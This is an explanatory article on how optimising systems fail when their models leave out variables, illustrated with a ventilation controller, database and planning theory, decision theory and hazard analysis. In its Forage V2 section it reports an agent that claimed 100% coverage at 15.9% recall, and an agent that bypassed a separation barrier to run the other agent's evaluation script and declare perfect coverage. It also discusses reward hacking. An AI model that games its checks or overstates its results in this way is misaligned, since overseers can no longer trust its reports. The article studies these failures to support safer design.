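# Closed-world assumptions and uncontrolled variables in optimising AI systems

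## What an optimising system assumes about its world

An optimiser is a system or procedure that searches for the action, plan or policy with the best score on an objective. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Route planners, warehouse schedulers, building controllers and game-playing programs are optimisers, and so is the procedure that trains a neural network. An optimiser usually compares actions in a model of the world. The model contains only what its designers wrote into it or what a learning procedure extracted from data, so anything left out of it cannot affect the score.

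The closed-world assumption is that anything the model does not contain is false, absent or irrelevant. Engineers rely on it constantly, mostly with good results, since a model that included everything would be useless. It causes problems in an open world, where objects, causes or events outside the model can occur and matter. There, the optimiser's chosen action may greatly change an omitted variable, which is a quantity that matters to the outcome but is missing from the model, the objective or both.

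A controller repeatedly measures a process and adjusts its inputs to keep it near a target. An office ventilation controller, for example, might run a heater and a damper, a flap that sets the proportion of outdoor to recirculated air entering the rooms. Its objective is to hold the rooms at 21 °C using as little heating energy as possible. Its model covers the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature, the heat that leaks through the walls and the heat needed to warm incoming air. People in the rooms breathe out carbon dioxide, which outdoor air carries away, but neither the model nor the objective has a variable for carbon dioxide. In cold weather, the controller therefore treats outdoor air only as something that takes energy to heat.

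### The parts of the problem

Written out, the controller's problem has this form:

minimise $f(x, y)$ over $x$, subject to $g(x, y) \le 0$ and $y = m(x, w)$.

The system sets the decision variables $x$, which are heater output and damper position. The model $m$ predicts the results $y$, here indoor temperature and energy use, from those settings and from conditions $w$ that the system takes as given, such as the weather. The constraints $g$ keep the temperature close to 21 °C, and the objective $f$ is energy use. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) divides the same structure into decision variables, objectives and constraints, and includes the physical relations between variables in the constraints. Keeping the model separate makes its omissions easier to find.

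An optimising system assumes that its decision variables cover every available option. The controller, for example, has no variable for opening a window. Laufer and colleagues describe an optimisation that reduces a regulatory fine to a single dollar figure and leaves out the bureaucratic and deliberative processes that produce real fines. The system also assumes that its model includes every causal link between the settings and the results. A public transport planning model may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. A delivery company may give each truck a fixed number of miles per gallon, although the true figure varies with speed, traffic lights and the grade of fuel. Neither simplification is a mistake in itself, but the fixed mileage becomes a problem when the optimiser has to choose between a motorway and a route with forty sets of traffic lights.

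The system treats the constraints as the full list of what makes an action unacceptable, and the objective as the full list of what makes one acceptable action better than another. Let $z$ be the carbon dioxide in the rooms. Since $z$ appears in neither $f$ nor $g$, the system ranks two damper positions equally if they use the same energy and give the same temperature. If one of them uses one watt less, the system prefers it, whatever the effect on $z$.

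Problems in which one action changes the conditions for the next are usually expressed as Markov decision processes, the standard model in planning and in reinforcement learning (training by reward). At each step the system is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s, a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The optimiser looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: $E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$. The states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities each involve a separate assumption of completeness.

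| Part | What it takes to be complete | A gap in the ventilation case |
|---|---|---|
| States | The current state holds everything in the past that bears on the future | A room at 21 °C with cold walls and one with warm walls are the same state, yet they cool at different rates |
| Actions | The system has no options beyond those on the list | Asking the staff to open a window is not an action |
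| Transition probabilities | The probabilities of the listed next states add up to one, so none is left for anything else | A jammed damper has probability zero if no state describes it |
| Rewards | Nothing outside the state and the action can change the reward | Fresh and stale air at 21 °C earn the same reward |

A well-known extension, the partially observable Markov decision process, allows for uncertainty about which state the system is in. This helps with noisy sensors, but the list of possible states is still fixed.

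### What a missing entry means

The term "closed-world assumption" comes from research on databases. Raymond Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, which came out as a book chapter in 1978, distinguished two ways of answering questions from a store of facts. Under the open-world assumption, the only answers are those that the stored facts prove, and where they prove neither yes nor no the matter stays unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, failure to prove yes counts as no. An airline's database shows the difference:

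Under the closed-world assumption, a system takes any statement that is not listed as true to be false. For example, if the system's data lists Air Canada flight 203 as connecting Toronto and Vancouver, but does not list Air Canada flight 103 as connecting Vancouver and Toulouse, the system concludes that flight 103 does not connect those two cities.

Formally, a system that makes the closed-world assumption adds to its database the negation of every basic fact that does not follow from the database, then answers questions from the enlarged set.

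The closed-world assumption saves having to store false facts. Reiter's toy example is a school with four teachers and three students, which gives twelve possible pairings, of which four are real. If only those four are stored, an open-world system asked which teachers do not teach student B cannot return any. A closed-world system returns the two teachers not paired with B, as would anyone reading the list. Without the assumption, someone would have to enter the other eight pairings as false to get the same answer, and in a database of realistic size the false entries would far outnumber the true ones.

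The method, in Reiter's words, "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented." Reiter thought most applications met this condition. His companion paper, *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), shows what happens when one does not. If the people who keep the schedule are unsure whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago, and so enter nothing, the system concludes that it doesn't. The system can't distinguish a flight that doesn't exist from one that nobody checked. An airline timetable can be treated as complete because the airline decides which flights exist and then lists them, but no one compiles a complete record like this for the air in an office.

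The closed-world assumption can also produce a contradiction. If a maintenance log records that one of two dampers has jammed, but not which, then neither damper can be proved to have jammed. Under the assumption, both count as not jammed, which contradicts the log. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are facts and rules with at most one positive conclusion each. Plain lists of facts meet this condition, but records that contain an unresolved "either/or" may not.

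Planning programs adopted the closed-world assumption because it let them work with fewer stated facts. Reiter's example in the companion paper is the blocks world, a tabletop of toy blocks that early AI researchers used as a test bed. Describing one scene with a table, three cubes and two pyramids takes five positive facts. Without the assumption, it also takes eight specific negative facts (this cube does not support that one) and seven general negative rules. "Most of what we know about any world is negative," Reiter wrote, and the blocks-world planners of the 1970s left that part out. He also warned that a system can answer questions from positive facts alone, but needs the negative rules to detect an impossible new entry, such as a cube resting on a block that it supports. This warning still applies to anyone who feeds sensor data into a model.

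### Effects and obstacles nobody wrote down

Planning adds change over time, which raises the frame problem, an older AI puzzle about how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object that somebody paints blue and then moves to the garden. Given one rule about painting and one about moving, logic alone does not yield that the object is still blue at the end, because neither rule says that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Adding a rule for each non-effect works, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N such rules. Planners instead assume that an action changes nothing except what the model lists or implies, so old facts stay true by default. Reiter called this the "STRIPS assumption", after an early planning program, and treated it as a mirror image of the closed-world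 assumption, which takes missing facts to be false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that logicians have more or less solved the technical problem of how to write the default concisely and reason with it soundly. Their solution does not ensure that the list of effects is right. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates only the cup's position, it misses that a spoon resting in the cup has moved as well. Philosophers took up the wider problem of how any system could establish that it has caught every such consequence, and that problem remains open.

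The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition that must hold for an action to work. The standard example comes from John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980). To cross a river by rowboat, a traveller needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always think of another condition. McCarthy's remedy was a formal rule for jumping to a conclusion, which assumes that the only things that can prevent the crossing are those whose existence follows from the known facts. He pointed out that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. He also imagined someone solving a river-crossing puzzle who keeps proposing a bridge half a mile upstream because the puzzle does not exclude one. This misses the point of the puzzle, but asking about a bridge would be sensible at a real river, so McCarthy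 held that his rule gives inferences in puzzles and only conjectures in life.

McCarthy argued that giving the bridge, or the leak in the boat, a small probability does not solve the problem. People usually settle on the normal reading of a situation before any such possibility occurs to them, so they never assign it a probability. His argument also applies to a Markov decision process, whose transition probabilities add up to one over the listed states and so can express uncertainty only among those states.

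### Small worlds

The same difficulty arises in decision theory. Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) defines a state of the world as a description "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed." An act then attaches a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten, and can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two states and three acts give six consequences, from a six-egg omelette to five ruined eggs. If the cook may not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelette, Savage splits each state in two, one version for each answer, which makes four states. The same method can handle any other doubt once someone has raised it.

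If followed fully, the method would require a person to choose one policy for their entire life, considering every possible state of the universe. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and observed that nobody could plan even a picnic that way. People make real decisions in small worlds, which they construct from what he called the grand world. A small world merges the grand world's states without dropping any. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" is one state in a world of one egg but covers 2,048 states in a world of a dozen, because each of the other eleven may be good or bad. The ventilation model merges states in the same way. Every real condition of the office falls under some temperature, but "21 °C" covers both fresh air and very bad air.

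A small world also simplifies outcomes. In Savage's example, Mr Jones is choosing between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The simple analysis treats these as three sure results, but how good the convertible turns out to be depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and whether he should buy any car depends on whether illness in the family is about to empty his savings. A result that the small world treats as final, such as owning the convertible or "21 °C at low energy", is an act with uncertain consequences in the grand world.

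Savage went on to ask whether a small world can look sound from inside and still mislead, and found that it can. Let $g$ and $h$ be two prizes, with $h$ the better. The probability that a person's small-world bets imply for an event $B$ is

$Q(B) = P(B) \times \dfrac{E(h - g \mid B)}{E(h - g)}$,

where $P$ is the person's probability in the grand world and $E$ an expected value. The two agree only if the prize is worth as much, on average, when $B$ happens as it is overall. Suppose a dry summer has probability one half and a convertible is worth twice as much in a dry summer as in a wet one. Jones, offered a convertible as the prize in a bet on the weather, will bet as though a dry summer had probability two thirds. His choices can satisfy every one of Savage's consistency conditions while the implied probability is wrong. Savage thought people were unlikely to be taken in by such a case,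 but he had no usable test for it and called that "to say the least, ground for caution." For anyone assessing an optimiser, this means that a model's internal consistency is weak evidence that it has left out nothing important.

Savage offered no rule for choosing a small world either, and suspected that it comes down to judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that later economists forgot the theory's restriction to small worlds. On Binmore's reading, the theory applies only where a person can work out the implications of every possible piece of news in advance, and in large worlds such as science or finance no one can even guess which possibilities will be under discussion later. More computing power lets more problems be treated as small worlds, but not all of them. Binmore keeps the theory as a modelling tool and rejects only the claim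 that it is the one rational method everywhere, which seems the right lesson for engineers too. Ben Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, lecture notes for a graduate seminar, also calls optimal control (the design of controllers by optimisation) "a small world framework". Recht says designers have to write whatever they care about into the cost, the constraints or the heuristics of the solution method, because an instruction only to minimise cost yields a fragile design.

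### Three cases that look alike

An uncontrolled variable is a quantity the system neither sets nor holds to a target, whether or not it appears in the system's model. This covers three situations, and people who confuse them tend to reassure themselves about one when they are facing another.

The ventilation model includes the outdoor temperature, which the controller cannot change. This kind of variable is easier to handle, because the controller can measure the cold and compensate for it, and engineers can simulate a hard winter before the system goes live. It is harder to handle a variable that the model includes and the controller affects, but for which nobody set a target. Indoor humidity would be an example if the designers had included it to get the heat calculation right. The software would compute it every minute, but it would still be an omitted variable because it is missing from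 the objective.

Whoever built the model knew about carbon dioxide and left it out. Perhaps the building had no sensor for it, the old windows leaked so much air that nobody needed one, or another team was responsible for it. Such reasons can be good at the time and later stop applying without any change to the model, for instance when the landlord replaces the windows. A deliberate omission shows that somebody once made a judgement, but it is poor evidence that the judgement still holds once an optimiser is choosing the damper position.

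The third case is a variable that nobody thought of. Suppose that two years after installation, a tenant starts gluing furniture in a back room with an adhesive that gives off harmful fumes. No review of the original design would have listed those fumes. Whether a variable belongs to this case or to the second, like carbon dioxide, also depends on who is consulted about the design. A software team given only temperature logs and energy bills might never think of carbon dioxide, but one conversation with a ventilation engineer would move it from the third case to the second.

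Designers can use simulation and better forecasts to deal with a variable that is already in the model. If a variable is missing from the model but somebody knows about it, designers can learn of it by asking the right people, and then add it, constrain it or measure it. If nobody has thought of the variable, they can only monitor more of the world than the model needs, leave some slack in the optimisation and make sure that someone can stop the system.

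The order of the checks follows from this. Designers first list what the model leaves out, because they can't design a test for a variable they haven't identified. They then predict which way optimisation will push each item on the list. Next, they test a feedback controller against delays and vibrations that its model lacks, a policy planned or trained inside a model against that model's errors, and the objective against ways to score well while defeating its purpose. Before choosing defences, they also have to allow for people and other systems that may change their behaviour in response to the optimiser. The defences are to optimise for a range of possible worlds instead of one, and to limit side effects and the strength of the optimisation. Testing and supervision outside the model come last and continue for as long as the system runs, because variables the model omits can first appear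 long after deployment, as the furniture glue does in the second year.

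## Listing what the model leaves out

An inventory of omissions is a written list of what the model and the objective leave out. Drawing one up mainly takes time from people who know the real setting.

### Seven headings and two questions

The list has a heading for each part of the problem: states, dynamics (how actions and time change the state), objective, constraints, available actions, other agents and time horizon. Under each heading, the designers list what the real situation contains that the model does not. Missing states are usually quantities that nobody measures, and missing dynamics are often delays or links between variables. For the objective and constraints, the designers can ask what people would complain about if the system did exactly what its specification requires. For actions, they can ask what a competent person in the same job could do. Other agents are the people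 and automated systems that may respond to the optimiser. The time horizon heading covers effects that arrive after the period over which the system adds up its score.

For each item, the designers then record whether they think the system can affect it and whether anyone cares about it. Here is one entry per heading for the ventilation controller. A real inventory would have many more.

| Heading | What is missing | Can the controller affect it? | Does anyone care? |
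|---|---|---|---|
| States | Carbon dioxide in the rooms | Yes, through the damper | Yes, the people breathing it |
| Dynamics | The delay between turning up the heater and a warmer room | No, but it can respond badly to the delay | Yes, if the temperature swings |
| Objective | Wear on the damper motor | Yes, by making constant small adjustments | Yes, the maintenance team |
| Constraints | A minimum supply of outdoor air | Yes, through the damper | Yes, staff and the landlord |
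| Actions | Asking staff to open a window | Not until somebody gives it a way to send messages | Yes, on a stuffy day |
| Other agents | Staff who plug in fan heaters | Yes, by leaving a corner of the office cold | Yes, whoever pays for electricity |
| Time horizon | Mould after several damp winters | Yes, by keeping moist air indoors | Yes, the landlord and later tenants |

Items with a yes in both columns need the most attention. If people care about something that the system cannot affect, the designers need a way to measure or forecast it. If the system can affect something that nobody seems to care about, the designers should record whom they asked and when, because the next tenant may answer differently. An empty cell should mean that nobody has checked, since reading it as "no" would repeat the closed-world assumption.

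### Classifying side effects and faulty objectives

A side effect is a change to the world that the objective neither asks for nor penalises. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe the undesired ones by seven properties:

- how severe the effect is
- whether anyone can reverse it
- whether the system can avoid it and still do its task
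- how often it occurs
- whether it always follows from its triggering conditions or only sometimes
- how much of it the system can observe
- whether it stops the system from completing its task.

Stale air in the office is reversible and common in cold weather, and it can be avoided with some loss of heat. A controller without a carbon dioxide sensor cannot detect it, and it does not stop the controller from holding 21 °C. Side effects that do not interfere with the task are absent from the usual performance figures, and Saisubramanian and colleagues note that they are typically difficult to identify at design time.

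The seven properties help designers describe and rank known side effects, but not find new ones. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, designers often do not know about side effects in advance because they are inherently hard to foresee, a system may be deployed in a different setting from the one where it was tested, and people's preferences vary between individuals and cultures. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia, and a design team whose members all sleep in beds would be unlikely to list it.

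Other omissions are in the objective itself. The true objective is what the designers want, including what they did not write down, and the proxy objective is the measurable stand-in that the system optimises. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three ways the two can differ, and the traffic examples below come from that paper.

| Error | What goes wrong | In traffic control | In the office |
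|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The proxy has the right quantities but the wrong balance between them | Too small a penalty for acceleration, and so for carbon emissions | Saving energy counts for so much that the rooms are always slightly cold |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands in for the one that matters | Average speed replaces average commute time | Air temperature replaces comfort |
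| Scope | The proxy measures too small an area or too short a period | Speed on highways only, which pushes congestion onto local streets | Temperature only in rooms that have sensors |

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained systems on the proxies and scored the resulting policies on the true objective. Five proxies led to policies that scored badly: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, and one of the apparently harmless misweightings, in the Atari game, did lower the true score when training went on for longer. Even so, the results suggest that designers should look for missing and substituted quantities before they fine-tune a proxy's weights. The researchers wrote the true objectives,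 so the experiments include only variables that someone had already thought of.

Records of normal operation may not reveal a bad proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a proxy can track the true objective in the situations that ordinary behaviour reaches and diverge from it without limit everywhere else.

### Working back from the harm

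Hazard analysis takes the opposite route, from the harm back to the system. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry, treats harm as the result of inadequate control. This can happen even when every component works as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out its four stages:

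1. Analysts name the losses that stakeholders will not accept, and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss when conditions around it are at their worst.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows every person, team or program that gives commands, what each one commands and what feedback it receives.
3. They take each command and ask whether it could lead to a hazard if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time.
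4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command.

In the office, one command is "open the damper". If the damper stays shut while the rooms are full, the air goes stale. If it opens while a lorry is idling beside the air intake, exhaust fumes come in. It may also open only after a long meeting has ended, or close before the air has cleared. The lorry is not in the inventory table above. The analyst thought of it because they had to ask how a normally correct command could do harm.

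Mylius reports a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working only part-time for five months, found defects affecting the reliability of a service. According to Google, finding these defects at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that judgement relies on hindsight.

STPA covers only the losses that analysts name and the controllers they draw. Analysts use language-model tools to look for hazards in systems such as aircraft and infusion pumps, but never in the tools themselves. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds hazards that the usual analysis never raises. For example, the tool could email a report with unresolved validation errors, and someone could steer the whole analysis by tampering with the description of the target system.

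ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, is a car industry standard that allows for hazards nobody has listed. It deals with hazards that arise without any fault, because the specification has gaps or because sensors and software do not perform well enough. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. In ISO's 2021 draft, known hazardous scenarios are Area 2 and unknown hazardous scenarios are Area 3. Each has its own clause on evaluation, and the draft includes an annex on using STPA. Both the draft and the final version also have a clause, absent from ISO's earlier 2019 specification, on what to watch for once customers are using the function.

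*Automotive Industry Insights*, published by the standards association ASAM, explains that developers have to show that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones is sufficiently low. A list of known hazards, even one that looks complete, addresses only the first requirement. Developers also need evidence about how often new hazards still turn up. An office controller hardly needs a 181-page standard, but its inventory can also include an entry for hazards not yet known, with a budget for finding them.

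### Language models that extend the list

Language models contain a lot of everyday knowledge, so researchers have begun to use them to suggest what a planner's model lacks. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes HUME, a system that does this for household robots. The robot starts with a map of the furniture and a list of actions with their conditions and effects. It then receives an instruction, such as to serve a heated chicken burger. A language model compares the goal with the robot's model and proposes hypotheses about what is missing, for example that there is a burger in the fridge, that it is chicken and that the microwave will heat it.

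Each hypothesis comes with a condition for checking it, such as holding the burger up to the camera. The planning program marks the hypothesis as true, false or unknown. An action that relies on an unknown hypothesis carries ten times the penalty of a normal one, so the plan with the lowest total penalty usually checks the hypothesis first. A second model, which can interpret images, evaluates the result. If it rejects the hypothesis, the language model generates another.

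Xiao and colleagues compared six planners, three using a conventional planning program and three using a language model (GPT-4.1, from 2025). In each group, one planner had no added knowledge, one took the hypotheses as fact and one treated them as uncertain. The tests covered a blocks world with appliances whose effects the robot had to discover, eight tasks each run three times in each of five simulated houses, and five tasks each run three times with a real robot in a home. Planners without added knowledge consistently failed. Planners that treated hypotheses as uncertain succeeded more often than those that took them as fact, and also did better on a score combining success with route length. Without the checks, a robot looking for a remote control with a red button might put away the first remote it found.

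In a separate demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds without information about what the "increase" button did. The language model predicted that each press would add ten seconds. When the robot pressed the button and the display rose by only five, the system corrected its model of the button and set the timer to 40 seconds. This kind of correction directly remedies one part of the frame problem, which is that the list of an action's effects may be incomplete or wrong.

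HUME needs the instruction to name the missing concepts, as "heated" and "chicken" do, and for an inventory this limitation matters more than its success rates. The system looks for what the robot needs to reach its goal, not for what the robot might damage on the way. An instruction to hold the rooms at 21 °C would not lead it to propose carbon dioxide. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future versions could also learn missing concepts from failures, but stale air never makes the ventilation controller fail at its task. The limitation comes from HUME's design, so a stronger language model would not remove it.

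Designers can ask a language model what else a ventilation controller might affect. A current model would almost certainly mention carbon dioxide. It is harder to tell when the model's list is complete, and the model's own assessment is poor evidence. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes experiments in which AI agents had to collect every item in an archive of government announcements and in a collection of historical publications. An agent working alone reported 100% coverage when its actual recall, the share of existing items it had found, was 15.9%. Xie calls this "denominator blindness". The agent may correctly count what it has found, but it badly underestimates how much there is to find.

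Xie's remedy is to give the two jobs to separate agents. One collects items, and the other estimates the total from independent evidence such as site maps and archive indexes. Neither can see the other's code. Recall rose to 98.8% with this arrangement. However, the agents must not be able to bypass the separation. Xie's project page for *Forage V2* describes an agent that got round an early version of the barrier and ran the other agent's evaluation script. Two rounds later it declared perfect coverage, and the system stored the shortcut as a lesson for future runs.

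Agreement between searches can also mislead. A later task was to collect data on all of Nvidia's desktop graphics cards. Estimates of the total ranged from 265 to 411, partly because it is debatable what counts as a separate product. Three runs that started with notes from a stronger model all arrived at 266. Xie takes this as a sign that the notes improve the estimate. They may well, but runs that share notes would also agree if the notes were wrong. People who review an inventory should therefore make their own lists before they see anyone else's.

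### An oscillator that became a radio receiver

Independent reviewers can still list only what they can imagine. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an optimiser that used something none of the experimenters had listed. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. It had to work without the capacitors that normally set the timing. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs so far and tests the results, connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Each design ran as a physical circuit, and its score depended on how strong its output was and how close its frequency was to the target.

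Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, which stayed steady for the two milliseconds that each measurement took. Tracks on the circuit board acted as the aerial. The experimenters had anticipated the 50 Hz hum of the British mains and excluded it by giving no credit for frequencies up to 60 Hz, but they had not anticipated the signals from the PCs.

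Other circuits came to depend on the laboratory's equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because it gave them an electrical path to ground. Others stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering.

Radio signals from a neighbouring PC would have been marked "no" in both columns of the inventory, because the circuit could not affect them and nobody cared about them. They still mattered because they could affect the score. When a system learns or evolves on physical equipment, designers should therefore also ask whether each item could raise the score without the system doing its job.

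A simulation would not have revealed the problem. Bird and Layzell point out that whoever writes a simulation must specify in advance how the surroundings can act on the circuit. When they simulated the successful oscillators, with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits, the simulated versions did not oscillate.

The experiment is an extreme case, because Layzell had deliberately dropped the design rules that keep ordinary circuits predictable. It shows that an optimiser can exploit an unlisted channel, but not how often this happens. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases of unexpected solutions from several branches of modern AI, 16 of them newly documented accounts from the scientists involved, and concluded that such behaviour is commonplace. But they picked the cases for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often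 it occurs either.

### When to stop

A single item in an inventory can show that a system is unfit for use, if the system can push that item to a harmful value and no constraint or safeguard prevents this. Nobody can confirm that the inventory is complete, however, because there is no full list to compare it with. Xie could calculate a recall of 15.9% only because the true number of items was available for scoring.

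Two reviewers who work separately can at least estimate how much they have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times, and the same formula works for lists. If the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ items, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$\hat{N} = \dfrac{n_1 n_2}{m}$.

If two reviewers list 12 and 10 items, with 8 in common, they have found 14 different items out of an estimated 15. If only 4 are in common, they have found 18 out of an estimated 30 and should keep looking. The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every item is equally easy to find. Two engineers with the same training will tend to find and miss the same items, which makes the estimate too low. A small gap between the number found and the estimate therefore does not prove that the list is complete.

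In Xie's system, the evaluating agent decides when to stop by considering whether its estimate of the total has settled, whether any avenues remain and whether more work is likely to yield much. The search also has a fixed limit on the number of rounds. Designers can use a similar rule for an inventory. They can stop when somebody from a different background, such as a cleaner or a tenant, goes through the seven headings without seeing the designers' list and adds nothing that the system can affect and people care about. If the system could injure someone, they should repeat this with several such people and also carry out a full hazard analysis.

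The inventory also needs a date and a list of events that require a review. For the office, these would include new windows, a new tenant and a new use for a room. The list should also include changes to the optimiser, because a more powerful search may affect variables that the old one did not.

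## Predicting where optimisation pushes an omitted variable

Once designers have an inventory, they need to predict which way the optimiser will push each item and how far. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave what is probably the best-known general answer in *Of myths and moonshine*. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

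The statement is a useful warning, but it doesn't hold in every case. Suppose the ventilation controller can also set the brightness of its own display, and the display uses too little power for the model to include. Every brightness gets the same score, so the setting stays wherever the search leaves it. Scheduling and delivery problems often behave very differently, because engineers write many of them as linear programs, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. If a linear program with bounded variables has any solution, it has a best one at a corner of the permitted region, where at least as many limits are reached as there are variables. Where an omitted variable ends up depends on whether moving it to an extreme improves the score, which designers can often work out in advance with fairly simple calculations.

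### The ventilation case in numbers

The damper links carbon dioxide to heating energy. A person doing office work breathes out about 0.30 litres of carbon dioxide a minute, according to *Air pollution in Boston bars before and after a smoking ban*, so twenty people emit about 0.1 litres a second. Call this emission $G$ and the flow of fresh air $q$. Once the level has settled, the fresh air carries away as much carbon dioxide as the people add, and the rise above the outdoor level is

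$\Delta c = \dfrac{G}{q}$.

The power needed to warm the fresh air is

$P = \rho\, c_p\, q\, \Delta T$,

where $\rho$ is the density of air, $c_p$ its heat capacity and $\Delta T$ the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs*, a study of a simulated ventilation system, use 1.2 kg/m³ for the density and 1,005 J/(kg·K) for the heat capacity. With a difference of 20 degrees, each litre per second then takes about 24 watts to heat.

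| Fresh air for 20 people | Fresh air per person | Power to heat it | Steady rise in carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 L/s | 10 L/s | 4.8 kW | 500 parts per million (ppm) |
| 100 L/s | 5 L/s | 2.4 kW | 1,000 ppm |
| 50 L/s | 2.5 L/s | 1.2 kW | 2,000 ppm |
| 20 L/s | 1 L/s | 0.48 kW | 5,000 ppm |

Outdoor air contains roughly 400 ppm of carbon dioxide, so the bottom row corresponds to an indoor level of about 5,400 ppm. For comparison, *On the Development of Health-Based Ventilation Guidelines* proposes a base ventilation rate of 4 L/s per person, which keeps carbon dioxide below 1,500 ppm on average. The paper describes indoor levels above 3,000 ppm as occasional and brief.

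Halving the heating power doubles the rise, so each further kilowatt saved worsens the air more than the one before. Starting from 200 L/s, the first kilowatt saved adds about 130 ppm, and the last one saved before reaching 20 L/s adds about 3,400 ppm. Both kilowatts count the same in the objective. While the heater is running, nothing in the controller's problem keeps it from closing the damper to its smallest opening.

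The figures in the table are steady levels, which a short trial would not reveal. Suppose the office holds 600 cubic metres of air, or ten square metres of floor per person under a three-metre ceiling. *Review and Extension of CO2-Based Methods to Determine Ventilation Rates* puts the time needed to reach 95% of the final level at three complete air changes, which take two and a half hours at 200 L/s but 25 hours at 20 L/s. If the damper closes to 20 L/s when the staff arrive, CO2 rises by about 1,100 ppm after two hours and 3,100 ppm after eight. A two-hour trial would therefore measure about a fifth of the steady rise.

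The weather can reverse the direction of the push. On a mild day, twenty people and their computers may heat the office above 21 °C, and outdoor air then helps the controller hold its target. For this purpose, Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues include an "economiser", which takes in more outdoor air when it is cooler or drier than the air inside. A trial in May could therefore show the controller supplying plenty of fresh air for reasons that don't apply in January.

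### Why a shared resource drains what the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the intuition behind Russell's statement into a theorem. In their model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each feature that people care about. Higher is better for every feature, so the office would have a feature for the freshness of the air and not for carbon dioxide. The model makes these assumptions:

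- True utility $U(s)$, the score on the true objective, is continuous and increases with every feature.
- A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also increases with every feature. More of anything uses up more of what is available.
- Each feature $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.
- The proxy utility $\tilde{U}$ depends on fewer than $L$ of the features and is continuous and increasing in each of those.
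- The optimiser eventually brings the proxy as high as the feasible states allow.

The model does not otherwise restrict the optimiser's route. The theorem is that if the process settles at a state $s^*$, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound there.

Suppose the system has settled and the air is still fresher than its minimum. Making the air slightly less fresh would free some of the shared resource, because $C$ increases with every feature. The system could use that resource to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy score, so the system had not reached its best state. The same argument applies to any omitted feature above its minimum.

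The prediction depends on the system being able to trade the omitted feature for a rewarded one, which requires a resource that both use. If heating and cleaning had separate budgets, a system that neglected cleaning would gain nothing it could spend on heating. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out separate budgets by assuming a single constraint on the whole world that increases with every feature. This describes money or energy reasonably well in many organisations, but designers have to check whether it holds for each variable.

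An omitted variable may also reach its floor harmlessly, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) gives a case with two features constrained by $x + y \le 5$. True utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$ alone. Optimising the proxy sets $y$ to 5 and $x$ to zero, which also maximises true utility because a unit of $y$ adds twice as much as a unit of $x$.

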